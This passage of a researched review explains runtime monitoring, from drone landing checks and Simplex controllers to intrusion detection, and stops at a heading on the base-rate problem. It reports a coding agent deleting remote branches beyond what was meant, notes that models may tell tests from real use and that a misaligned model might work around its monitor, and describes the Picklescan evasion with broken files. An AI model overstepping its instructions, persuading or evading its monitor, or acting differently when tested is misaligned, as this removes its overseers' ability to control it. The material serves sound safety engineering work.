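# Runtime monitoring of deployed AI systems: methods, research coverage, and the divide between safety and security

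## What a runtime monitor does and what safety and security ask of it

A runtime monitor observes a system in use, checks whether its behaviour or conditions are acceptable, and triggers a response if they are not. The idea is older than modern AI. For example, a factory robot has a runtime monitor if it stops when its laser scanner detects an obstacle closer than its braking distance. In AI systems, monitors check driverless cars' camera images, chatbots' conversations and software agents' commands.

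Two professions build runtime monitors. Functional safety engineers, whose discipline has its own formal standards, try to limit harm from faults and malfunctions in equipment and software. Security specialists try to stop people who attack or misuse a system, and their monitors descend from intrusion detection, the monitoring of computer activity for signs of attack or misuse. The two fields developed separately, as Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) recount in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. One practical question is whether AI systems are less protected as a result.

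### The monitoring loop

Most monitors run through the same four steps. They observe a signal, compute a score from it, compare the score with a threshold or rule, and respond. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, built a small and complete example for a drone that has to come down over a city after a failure. The drone photographs the ground from about 50 metres. A neural network labels every pixel as road, building, tree, person and so on, and ordinary software then ranks the patches of ground that appear free of roads, cars and buildings. The network works on a shrunken copy of the photograph, because labelling the full-size one takes about a minute. When the researchers gave the ranking software correct labels, it made no errors, so the danger lies in wrong labels. The monitor checks those, starting with the best-ranked patch:

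1. Observe: it cuts the patch out of the full-resolution photograph and runs the network on it again.
2. Score: for each pixel, the network gives every category a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1.
3. Compare: every category that scores above a threshold, τ, remains a possibility. If a pixel may be either tree or person, it passes, since the drone descends by parachute and the designers rate both as tolerable. If it may be either tree or road, the monitor rejects the patch.
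4. Respond: after a rejection the monitor moves to the next-best patch. If it rejects them all, the drone turns off its motors and opens the parachute where it is.

The fourth step, responding to a flag, gets the least study. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveyed monitors for systems that interpret sensor data and found that most research stops at raising a flag. Deciding what to do next is often harder. Engineers look for a safe state, such as a controlled stop, that the system can enter to avoid harm, but some systems have no obvious one. Emergency braking may be dangerous on a motorway, and handing the wheel back to a human driver is dangerous when there is no time to react. Software allows more responses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists logging, filtering or changing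 the content, flagging it, shutting the system down and triggering a failsafe.

Testing before release shows how one version of a system performed on cases chosen in advance, usually with known correct answers. A monitor has to judge a single live case, often within a fraction of a second and without a correct answer to compare against. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes monitoring as an extension of testing, needed because no test can cover every situation. Conditions also change after release. The review calls the change data drift when the inputs move away from the training data, and concept drift when the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes. Since correct answers are often missing in live use, engineers commonly watch for shifts in the inputs or predictions instead of measuring accuracy directly.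 A newer reason to monitor general-purpose models is that, according to Bengio and colleagues, they now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

### Where a monitor can look

The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) sorted monitors for robots by whether they read the model's inputs, internal activations or outputs. AI agents carry out tasks by calling software tools, so a monitor can also read an individual action or the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of states, actions and tool results that an agent produces during a task.

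An input monitor might check a car's camera image for water droplets before the image reaches the model. It needs no access to the model, which makes it easy to build separately. For the same reason, it can miss an ordinary-looking input that causes this particular model to fail.

A network's internal values provide some of that missing information, because two networks trained on the same data can still react differently to a new input. One method that Ferreira and colleagues describe records which neurons in a layer switch on for the training data, then flags a live input that produces an unfamiliar pattern. Choosing the layer is difficult because results vary from dataset to dataset and researchers have not agreed on guidelines.

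Output monitors examine the model outputs that the rest of the system will act on. A simple one for video checks for flicker. If the model detects a pedestrian in one frame, loses them in the next and then detects them again, at least one of those outputs is probably wrong.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in detail a monitor for the actions of the company's programming agent. A classifier examines the riskier commands before they run. In one incident from the company's log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent started deleting branches on the remote server. The monitor would block that, because the user may have meant only the local copies and the deletion is irreversible. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the designers removed the agent's own explanations so that the agent could not persuade the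 classifier to approve an action.

Some violations can be detected only by looking at earlier events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) separates rules that a monitor can check from the current call alone from rules that depend on the history of the run, such as a rule about where a payee's details came from. The payment command can look the same whether the payment is honest or dishonest. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that represents the run's history as a graph, with actions as nodes and their order as edges. Once the agent has chosen its next action, but before that action runs, the monitor provisionally adds it to the graph and checks whether the agent's behaviour is drifting. The distinction between action and trajectory monitors is not sharp in practice, since Anthropic's classifier also uses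 earlier messages and calls as context when judging a single command.

### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a monitor separates trouble from normal operation:

detection rate = real problems flagged ÷ all real problems

false alarm rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

They depend on the same threshold, τ. The drone in effect rejects a patch if any pixel's score for a forbidden category, such as road, is above τ, so lowering τ makes the monitor stricter. The figures below, for 20 hazardous and 80 harmless patches, are invented, but the pattern is general.

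| Threshold τ | Hazardous patches rejected | Detection rate | Harmless patches rejected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 2 of 80 | 2.5% |
| 0.20 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 8 of 80 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 32 of 80 | 40% |

Which row is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A missed road can kill someone. A false alarm rules out one safe landing spot, but if the monitor rejects every spot, the parachute can still open above a road. Improving both rates requires a score that better separates hazardous patches from harmless ones, because moving the threshold can't improve both at once. To compare scores fairly, researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of valid inputs and then report the detection rate. Another common measure, the AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen problem gets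 a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Anthropic published the detection and false alarm rates for its two-stage action monitor. The first stage is a fast filter instructed to err towards blocking. It caught 93.4% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage uses step-by-step reasoning to reconsider only the actions the first flagged. With both stages running, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the detection rate to 83%. Adding a second judgement is different from adjusting a single threshold, but the tradeoff is the same. The monitor interrupts 4 in every thousand harmless actions instead of 85, but misses a larger share of the dangerous ones.

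A false alarm here causes little disruption, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to proceed. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and escalates to the human.

The 83% detection rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases also include only problems that somebody noticed. The same two-stage monitor caught 94.3% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the miss rate on a set of purpose-built attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the company strengthened the classifier, but Anthropic warns against reading that as the miss rate on real traffic. A detection rate depends on the cases tested as well as the monitor, and on what the evaluators count as a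 problem. Ferreira and colleagues argue for counting the model's actual errors, since an unfamiliar input may be harmless and a familiar one may still cause an error.

### Faults, adversaries and a dispute over words

Functional safety engineers prepare for faults and unsuitable conditions, such as a damaged sensor, fog, or a street scene unlike anything in the training data. Security specialists start from the assumption that an attacker, unlike fog, will adapt to the monitor.

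*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between safety and security with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. If noise garbles the text, the checksum no longer matches and the receiver notices. This works well for noise but is nearly useless against forgery, because someone who alters the text on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. Detecting forgery requires a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key.

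The same contrast appears in how the two fields calculate. In the account that Qi and colleagues give, safety work usually minimises average loss over the cases a system is likely to meet, and security work minimises the worst loss an adversary can cause. In symbols, with θ for the design of the system and L for the loss on a case x:

safety: choose θ to minimise E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from the expected conditions

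security: choose θ to minimise max L(θ, x), with x ranging over everything the attacker can do

A failure that would happen by chance once in a million times can happen every time if an attacker controls the trigger. A high detection rate on ordinary cases can therefore reassure a safety engineer but mean little to a security specialist, who wants to know how hard people have tried to defeat the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues list adversarial inputs, such as lines painted on a road to mislead a car, as a separate threat that is likely to fool general-purpose monitors.

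Researchers define safety and security differently. Lin and colleagues define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding intentional attack. They object to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report for putting malicious use under safety. Bengio and colleagues kept the broad usage in the 2026 edition. In its glossary, they call a system safe if it is "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and reserve security for resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write scam letters is therefore a safety problem under the report's definition, but more naturally a security problem under Lin and colleagues' definition.

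Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by what needs protecting. Safety concerns harm that the system does to its surroundings, while security concerns protecting the system itself from malicious actors. This distinction usually gives the same answer as one based on intent, but not always. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, produces bomb-making instructions too naive to work. Critics say that this creates no practical hazard, but from a security point of view the system failed because its guardrail broke. Qi and colleagues also cite researchers who treat security as part of safety and others who do the reverse, and they point out that Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have a single word for both.

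Disagreement over what "safety" means can leave gaps in regulation. Academics may call for "AI safety" rules and assume these include protection against attackers, while officials used to the narrower meaning leave it out. There is a precedent in medical devices, where the US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk management framework for safety but in 2014 had to issue separate guidance so that manufacturers would explicitly consider cybersecurity. The word is just as ambiguous when applied to monitors. A chatbot's "safety filter" may often deal with deliberate misuse and a car's "safety monitor" with bad weather, so it is hard to tell from the shared label what either can withstand.

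From here on, functional safety means limiting harm from faults, malfunctions and unsuitable conditions. Security means protecting a system, and anyone who could be harmed through it, from people who attack or misuse it. Malicious use counts as a security problem even when nobody has broken into anything.

A misaligned model fits badly under any of these definitions. Anthropic lists four reasons why its agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, and a misaligned model pursuing a goal of its own. The first two belong to functional safety and the third to security. The fourth is a malfunction because there is no outside attacker, but the model may be able to work around the monitor, which is the situation security specialists prepare for. Anthropic's monitor blocks the action in all four cases.

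## Monitoring in functional safety: standards and system designs

Functional safety engineers design a monitor to prevent a particular accident. They list the ways in which the equipment could hurt people before they choose a sensor or a detection method. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, takes most of its safety vocabulary from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard for industrial equipment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is one that may result in harm. A safety function is meant to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". On that definition, a monitor that looks for anything unusual is not a safety function until someone links it to a hazardous event that it helps to prevent.

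### From a hazard to a threshold

For a driverless car on a city street, engineers might derive one monitor like this:

1. Hazard analysis: they list hazardous events and rate each by how probable and how severe the harm is. One entry is that the planning software fails to brake and the car hits a stationary obstacle.
2. Safety requirement: the car must stop before it reaches any stationary obstacle in its lane.
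3. Monitored condition: the requirement has to become something the car can measure. Here that is the distance to the nearest obstacle, D, and the car's speed, v.
4. Safe state: the car stands still in its lane, which is tolerable on a city street.
5. Deadline: they work out how long the car can wait and still stop in time.
6. Threshold: they convert the deadline into a distance at which the monitor must trigger the brakes.

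The last two steps are simple physics. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the obstacle is 60 m away, and the brakes take 5 m/s off the speed every second. With a for the braking rate:

stopping distance = v² ÷ 2a = 400 ÷ 10 = 40 m

time left = (D − stopping distance) ÷ v = (60 − 40) ÷ 20 = 1 second

Within that second, the sensor must detect the obstacle, the monitor must decide, and the brakes must engage. The margin shrinks quickly as speed increases, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

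| Speed | Braking rate | Stopping distance | Time left at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 40 m | 1.0 s |
| 20 m/s | 4 m/s² (wet road) | 50 m | 0.5 s |
| 24 m/s | 5 m/s² | 57.6 m | 0.1 s |
| 25 m/s | 5 m/s² | 62.5 m | none |

Driving 20% faster uses up 90% of the time. An accurate monitor that takes half a second to compute its score may be fast enough in the first row but too slow to be useful in the third.

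The same formula gives the threshold. If detection and reaction together take 0.6 seconds, the car covers 12 m in that time, so the monitor has to trigger at 52 m. To reduce false alarms, engineers might require three consecutive camera frames to show the obstacle before the monitor triggers. At ten frames per second, this adds 0.2 seconds and moves the threshold out to 56 m. The tradeoff between missed problems and false alarms therefore also depends on how long detection takes.

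Engineers also have to decide how dependable the monitor must be. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, and the car and aircraft industries have equivalents. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, gives the tolerated rate for the most critical systems as around one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation, or one in about 114,000 years. It compares this with the 99% accuracy that counts as excellent for ordinary AI. A network that judges ten images a second with 99% accuracy makes 360 mistakes an hour. Most of those will be harmless, but no plausible amount of extra training would close the gap, so engineers usually rely on something much simpler than the network for safety.

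### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out this approach in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes the Simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system "retains the safety of the first while gaining the features of the second."

Sha gives a simple example, a sorting program, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a fast one. The fast program runs first, but a small verified component lets it only rearrange the items, not add, change or delete any, and then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead.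 The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person sorting by hand took its place.

Controlling a vehicle is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a single steering or throttle command is correct. Sha's answer is to check where the command would lead. A command of unknown quality is acceptable as long as the trusted controller could still rescue the system afterwards. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives precise definitions, which lead to the following procedure:

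1. The designers define the admissible states, meaning those that satisfy every safety constraint. For the car, these are all the states in which it has not hit anything.
2. Within these they find the recoverable states. From a recoverable state, the trusted controller can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car 10 m from a wall at 20 m/s is in an admissible state, but no controller can save it.
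3. In operation, the untrusted controller proposes a command. It can be a neural network or anything else.
4. A decision module works out whether the system could leave the recoverable states before the next check.
5. If it could, the trusted controller takes over.

In the earlier car example, the trusted controller does nothing except brake at 5 m/s², so a state is recoverable if D is at least v² ÷ 2a. Suppose the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds and the untrusted controller can accelerate by at most 3 m/s². In the worst case, by the next check the car has moved 2.0 m closer and sped up to 20.3 m/s, and it needs 41.2 m to stop from that speed. The module must switch whenever the obstacle is closer than 43.2 m. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage, the threshold rises by roughly 6 m.

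Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new, complex and efficient, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had by then been in use for more than 25 years. Under Sha's principle, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

#### What the guarantee assumes

Simplex offers a proof of safety, which very few monitoring methods do, but the proof requires the system to start in a recoverable state. It also requires the trusted controller and the decision module to run correctly in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, so an operating system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component, that the simple component always runs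 on time, and that it still works under all the faults the designers have assumed. One remedy Sha and collaborators pursued was to put the trusted part on its own programmable chip, where operating system faults can't affect it.

Other conditions concern the world outside the computer. The designers' model of the vehicle must be correct, the sensors must report the true state, and the conventional design assumes that the forbidden region is fixed in advance. If ice halves the car's braking rate to 2.5 m/s², for example, the stopping distance doubles to 80 m. The monitor still brakes only at 43.2 m, as designed, so the car crashes even though no component has failed. An attacker could cause the same result by feeding the radar a false distance.

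Researchers have tried to loosen some of these conditions. A controller simple enough for engineers to verify may also be conservative and work only in a small range of states, which causes frequent interruptions. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance by adding checks during operation. The paper proves the arrangement safe, and in one of its case studies neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) argues that existing methods for designing backups guarantee that the system will eventually be safe but set no deadline for getting there. Much depends on that deadline, even in the simplest braking example.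 The paper proposes backups that recover in time and cover as many states as possible.

### Run-time assurance for aircraft

Aviation took up the same idea under the name run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and at that rate it would have hit the ground in under nine more. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system took over and pulled it out of the dive. Hobbs and colleagues describe the pilot as the untrusted controller and the trusted controller as a single predefined manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

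This system is also the lead example in F3269, the *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) from ASTM, an international standards organisation. ASTM first published the standard in 2017, and the 2021 edition is current. It mainly concerns drones that contain a "complex function", meaning software or hardware not developed to normal aerospace standards, such as machine learning or a component bought from the car industry. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues worked on the revision, and their paper about it, *ASTM F3269*, traces the design back to the Simplex papers of 1998 and 2001.

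The architecture surrounds the complex function with four trusted components. An input manager checks the incoming data, for example by rejecting a compass reading outside 0 to 360 degrees. A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft or both. A recovery function can take over, and a switch passes on exactly one set of commands at a time.

The designer then sets two limits, one inside the other. The outer limit marks the edge of safe operation, and crossing it means the system has failed. The inner limit is the monitor's trigger threshold. The complex function controls the aircraft within the inner limit. Between the two limits, the recovery function takes control to bring the aircraft back within the inner one. Sometimes it can only keep the aircraft between the limits, which ASTM still counts as safe.

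The distance between the two limits depends on time, as it did for the car. ASTM requires the designer to quantify every delay between the sensor input and the end of the recovery. These delays include the time taken to detect that the aircraft has crossed the threshold, select a recovery function, start it, switch to it, carry out the manoeuvre and get back inside the threshold. A very early threshold would leave plenty of time to recover, but the ground collision system has to let pilots fly low on purpose, so it waits until impact is imminent.

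A monitor is of little use where no recovery is possible, and vice versa. ASTM expresses this as a formula for coverage, the set of operating conditions in which the protection applies:

coverage = (conditions where some recovery function works) ∩ (conditions where some monitor works)

The symbol ∩ means that both must hold. Suppose a drone's obstacle monitor works only in daylight, and its recovery function, a steep climb, needs at least 20% battery charge. The drone may use the complex function only in daylight and with at least 20% charge, unless the designer adds a monitor that works at night or a recovery function that needs less power. Nagarajan and colleagues state a slightly stricter condition than the formula, requiring that the monitor be able to trigger a *suitable* recovery function. A drone with a working engine monitor and a working obstacle-avoidance manoeuvre satisfies the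 formula but has no recovery function for an engine failure.

Nagarajan and colleagues also explain that the trusted parts need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed if it had been trusted instead. The method therefore keeps the rigour that regulators ask for, but applies it to components small enough to meet it. This is commercially attractive because a company can keep updating the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval.

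The recovery can be simple. In one application from their account, a German Aerospace Center cargo drone flies over unpopulated land, and if it leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a town. Losing the aircraft is acceptable because nobody is underneath. Robots that work among people rarely have such a simple option. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of robots controlled by learned models, points out that a sudden stop can itself be dangerous if the robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone.

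### Standards for machine learning

Older functional safety standards address accidents caused by malfunctions. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, covers hazards such as a short circuit in a brake controller or a programming error that makes it ignore the pedal. Driver assistance systems showed that hazards can also arise without a malfunction. A camera and its software can work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, where the intended function is inadequate for the situation.

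Machine learning makes it hard to separate faults from inadequate performance. A network that misreads one image in a hundred isn't broken, since nobody specified which images it should get right. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses the risks of AI in production road vehicles from inadequate outputs as well as from systematic errors and random hardware errors. It also describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use in an assurance case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

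The 2024 ISO/IEC technical report, TR 5469, applies beyond cars. It distinguishes three uses of AI around safety functions, and a monitor can appear in any of them:

- AI inside a safety function. The drone's landing monitor is an example, because it relies on a neural network.
- A safety function without AI that protects equipment under AI control. Simplex with a neural network as the untrusted controller fits here, and so does a laser scanner that stops a robot.
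- AI as a tool for designing safety functions, for instance to search simulations for cases that a monitor would miss.

An engineer needs different evidence depending on whether the monitor is conventional or a neural network. If a conventional monitor protects the equipment, the engineer can use established methods for the monitor and needs to know comparatively little about the AI. If the monitor is a neural network, those methods no longer fit, and the engineer has to work out how far to trust the network in the monitor instead of the one in the controller. ISO/IEC also warns that the behaviour of models that keep learning in use gradually moves away from what engineers tested, which undermines the original safety evidence.

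Neither document is settled. TR 5469 is guidance, and ISO and IEC are preparing a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, to follow it. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for the same three uses, to be applied together with existing functional safety standards. An entry from the British standards body BSI adds that the document discusses in general terms how security threats can affect safety, a first step towards joint safety and security standards. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period on 11 April 2026. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 "to be revised" on 10 February 2026, but lists both proposed replacement projects as abandoned. The 2024 edition is still the published one.

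Although standards are good evidence of what a profession expects of its members, they are poor evidence that the resulting monitors work. ASTM, for instance, advises designers to choose a threshold with "an acceptable false alarm rate" and to write that rate into the specification, but lets them choose the number. A company complies by deriving requirements from the standard, recording them and verifying that the system meets them. Two compliant drones could therefore have very different detection rates, and one could not tell from the standard which was better. The newer standards may also have little experience to draw on. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues found in a 2023 survey that no methods for developing safety-critical AI were generally accepted, and that the recent standards reflected little consolidated industry practice. TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 both came out within about fourteen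 months of that survey, which is a short time for an industry to learn what works.

### Monitoring the operational design domain

Engineers cannot list every input that a network will get wrong, so they often restrict the system to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which it is meant to work. For a driverless taxi, the ODD might be certain streets, dry or lightly wet roads, and speeds up to 50 km/h. An ODD monitor checks that these conditions still hold.

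The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) came from the car industry, and European aviation regulators have adapted it for machine learning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains that a conventional safety monitor checks for danger, whereas an ODD monitor checks whether the system is still within the limits of what it was designed to do. A self-driving taxi may drive well in light snow, but the monitor flags the snow because the system wasn't designed for it and may perform worse there. The flag doesn't always require an emergency response, and slowing down or making a planned stop may be enough.

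Many ODD conditions are easy to check with ordinary sensors, such as a satellite receiver for the taxi's position and a wheel sensor for its speed. Checking is harder for networks that interpret images, because their input is several million pixel values rather than a description such as "visibility 800 m" or "light rain". To check whether an image is within the ODD, an engineer has to specify what the permitted conditions look like in pixels.

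This is possible for geometry. In an illustrative example, an aircraft uses a camera to find the runway, and its ODD begins 3 km out. If the runway is 45 m wide and the camera spreads a 60-degree view over 2,000 pixels, the runway will appear about 26 pixels wide at that distance. Dario and colleagues describe earlier work that translated a landing system's ODD this way, by projecting the aircraft's position into the image and then using visual features that people rely on to spot a runway.

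Weather and light have no such formula. Fog lowers contrast, but so do dusk, a dirty lens and a runway the same colour as the surrounding ground. A contrast threshold strict enough to reject all fog would also reject many clear images, and bright runway lights could give a foggy image enough contrast to pass. Even the geometric rule is hard to check, because the monitor has to find the runway before it can test whether it is at least 26 pixels wide, and finding the runway is the network's own task. Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network, so an independent check is hard to build. More fundamentally, engineers often choose machine learning because they can't write down a full specification of the task, and an ODD expressed in pixels would be a large part of that specification.

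In practice, designers can monitor the conditions they can measure for the whole vehicle, and accept that the limits they set won't exactly match the limits of what the network can handle. An aircraft may be at the right distance, in permitted weather and at the right time of day, and the network may still miss the runway because of odd shadows. Dario and colleagues therefore add two other kinds of monitor. One looks for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training data. The other looks for out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, on which this particular network performs unacceptably, whether or not they resemble the training data. Their runway-detection experiment compares all three kinds of monitor on the same task.

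## Monitoring in security: founding papers and current guidance

Security monitoring grew out of billing on large shared computers. Owners logged every job so that they could charge for it, and the logs also showed who had used which files and when. In 1980 James Anderson, an American computer security consultant, advised a customer on how to use such logs to detect misuse. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) defines a threat as a possible deliberate, unauthorised attempt to read or manipulate information or to make a system unusable. The report uses "risk" for accidents caused by faulty hardware or badly designed software, and concentrates on threats. Anderson started with a list of people rather than the list of hazardous events that functional safety engineers start with.

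### Anderson's audit trails

Anderson ranked insiders by how hard they are to catch. A masquerader logs in with someone else's name and password, which adds activity to that person's record, perhaps at odd hours. A legitimate user who abuses their own access is harder to spot, because they may work at normal times on their usual files, and only the amount of data may stand out. Minor abuse, such as printing Snoopy calendars, would probably never show up. The clandestine user is the hardest to catch, because they control the machine well enough to stop it from recording them.

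Analyzing the log cannot reveal someone whose activity it did not record. Anderson therefore suggested that each major component keep its own audit trail, so that an intruder would have to subvert all of them. But this makes more work for whoever has to read the trails.

The detection methods were simple. To check a user's working hours, Anderson compared the number of log-ons in each hour of the day with the user's usual number:

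score = Σ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)², added up over the 24 hours

A is the usual count for an hour and B is the count on the day in question. Five sample users scored 0, 8, 11, 41 and 107, and a security officer might look into the last two. The method fails for anyone who works at all hours, since no time of day is abnormal for them.

For other measures, such as the length of a session or the number of files it used, a prototype program compared each session with earlier ones that used the same programs and files. It reported any value more than 2.58 standard deviations (a measure of how much values usually vary) from the average. If the values follow a bell curve, about 1% of ordinary sessions lie that far out (the report mistakenly gives 5%). Checking more measures produces more false alarms. With ten unrelated measures and a 1% false alarm rate on each, nearly 10% of ordinary sessions would trigger at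 least one false alarm.

The program ran once a day and produced a list of exceptions for the security officer. James P. Anderson Co. expected a security office to be interested in perhaps 50 to 100 cases at a time, some picked at random. A day's delay was acceptable because the purpose was to find out who had done something, which the officer could still do the next morning.

### Denning's profiles

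Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, developed this approach into a general method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning's hypothesis was that people who exploit a system's weaknesses have to use it abnormally, so a monitor can detect them without knowing which weakness they are exploiting. The model works like this:

1. Record: the system logs who did what to which object, any error, the resources used and the time. If a user tries to copy a program into a protected library, the log shows the copy command running, the program being read and the refused attempt to write.
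2. Measure: the monitor counts events, times the gaps between them or adds up the resources they use.
3. Profile: for each user or group, and each kind of activity, it stores a statistical description of normal behaviour.
4. Compare: it checks new activity against the profile.
5. Respond: if the activity is abnormal, it creates an anomaly record and can alert the security officer. It also updates the profile.

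Suppose a clerk averages 40 customer records per session, with a standard deviation of 10. If the monitor allows four standard deviations either way, it accepts anything up to 80 and flags a session that reads 300. Denning pointed out that, whatever the distribution, the chance of an ordinary value falling outside such limits is at most 1/d², where d is the number of standard deviations. For d = 4 that is 6.25%, but on a bell curve the chance would be only about 1 in 16,000. The false alarm rate therefore depends heavily on how the clerk's work varies, and a month-end report that requires 300 records would trigger the same alarm as the theft of 300 records.

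New users have no history to compare against. Anderson's prototype applied fixed limits to them until it had built up a record, and Denning proposed starting them on default profiles. Updating profiles creates a different weakness, because a patient attacker can gradually change what counts as normal. Someone who takes 5% more data each day will be taking ten times as much after seven weeks, yet no single day looks unusual if the profile follows recent behaviour closely.

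### Signatures and anomalies

Denning's method is an example of anomaly detection, which treats unusual activity as suspect. The main alternative is signature detection, in which someone decides in advance what bad behaviour looks like and the monitor searches for it. A signature might be a piece of code from a known virus or a sequence of commands from a known break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) sets out the usual arguments for each. Signatures catch known attacks quickly and efficiently but tend to miss new ones, and someone has to keep the list up to date. Anomaly detection may catch new attacks, as well as abuses of legitimate access that nobody could write a rule for. By 1988, researchers had already suggested combining the two.

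The writer of a signature also has to choose how general to make it, because a signature broad enough to catch more than one version of an attack also flags more harmless activity. The most ambitious tests up to 2000, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for the US defence research agency DARPA, found detection rates from about 20% to 90%, and the rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors. Axelsson adds that once a product is on sale, its makers can't keep the signatures secret, so competent attackers will vary their methods until they get through.

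That still happens with AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, includes a case from Hugging Face in *ATLAS* (2026), its public catalogue of attacks on AI. Hugging Face, a website where people share models, used a scanner called Picklescan to look for malicious code in uploaded files. The scanner could check a file only if it could unpack it completely. Attackers uploaded files that appear to have been damaged on purpose, so that the malicious code ran before the unpacking failed. The scanner didn't flag them. Hugging Face has since changed it to catch this particular trick.

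#### Why learned anomaly detectors were rare

Researchers published many monitors that learn what is normal, which seemed an obvious way to catch attackers who can get round signatures, but few organisations used them. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Berkeley network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why.

"Outside the Closed World" (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding things that are different. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but a network anomaly detector usually has only ordinary traffic to learn from and has to treat everything else as suspicious. This is a problem because ordinary traffic varies enormously, even over a few hours on the same network, and harmless events such as a new application or a misconfigured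 printer can also look unusual.

An alert that only flags traffic as unusual also leaves the operator to work out whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. Testing was poor as well. Companies rarely share real traffic because it contains private information, so researchers kept using a few public datasets that were by then about ten years old. The people being monitored may also be trying to avoid detection, a problem that book recommendation systems don't have.

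This argument rests on experience, not a count of products in use, but it fits the test results available at the time. It doesn't apply equally to every monitor that uses machine learning. A safeguard classifier, a model that screens another model's inputs or outputs for prohibited content, usually learns from labelled examples of prohibited and acceptable text. In that respect it is more like a spam filter, although it may still fail on kinds of attack missing from those examples.

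Sommer and Paxson's other reason was the consequences of errors. A poor book recommendation does almost no harm, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. The time lost to false alarms depends on how rare attacks are.

### The base-rate problem

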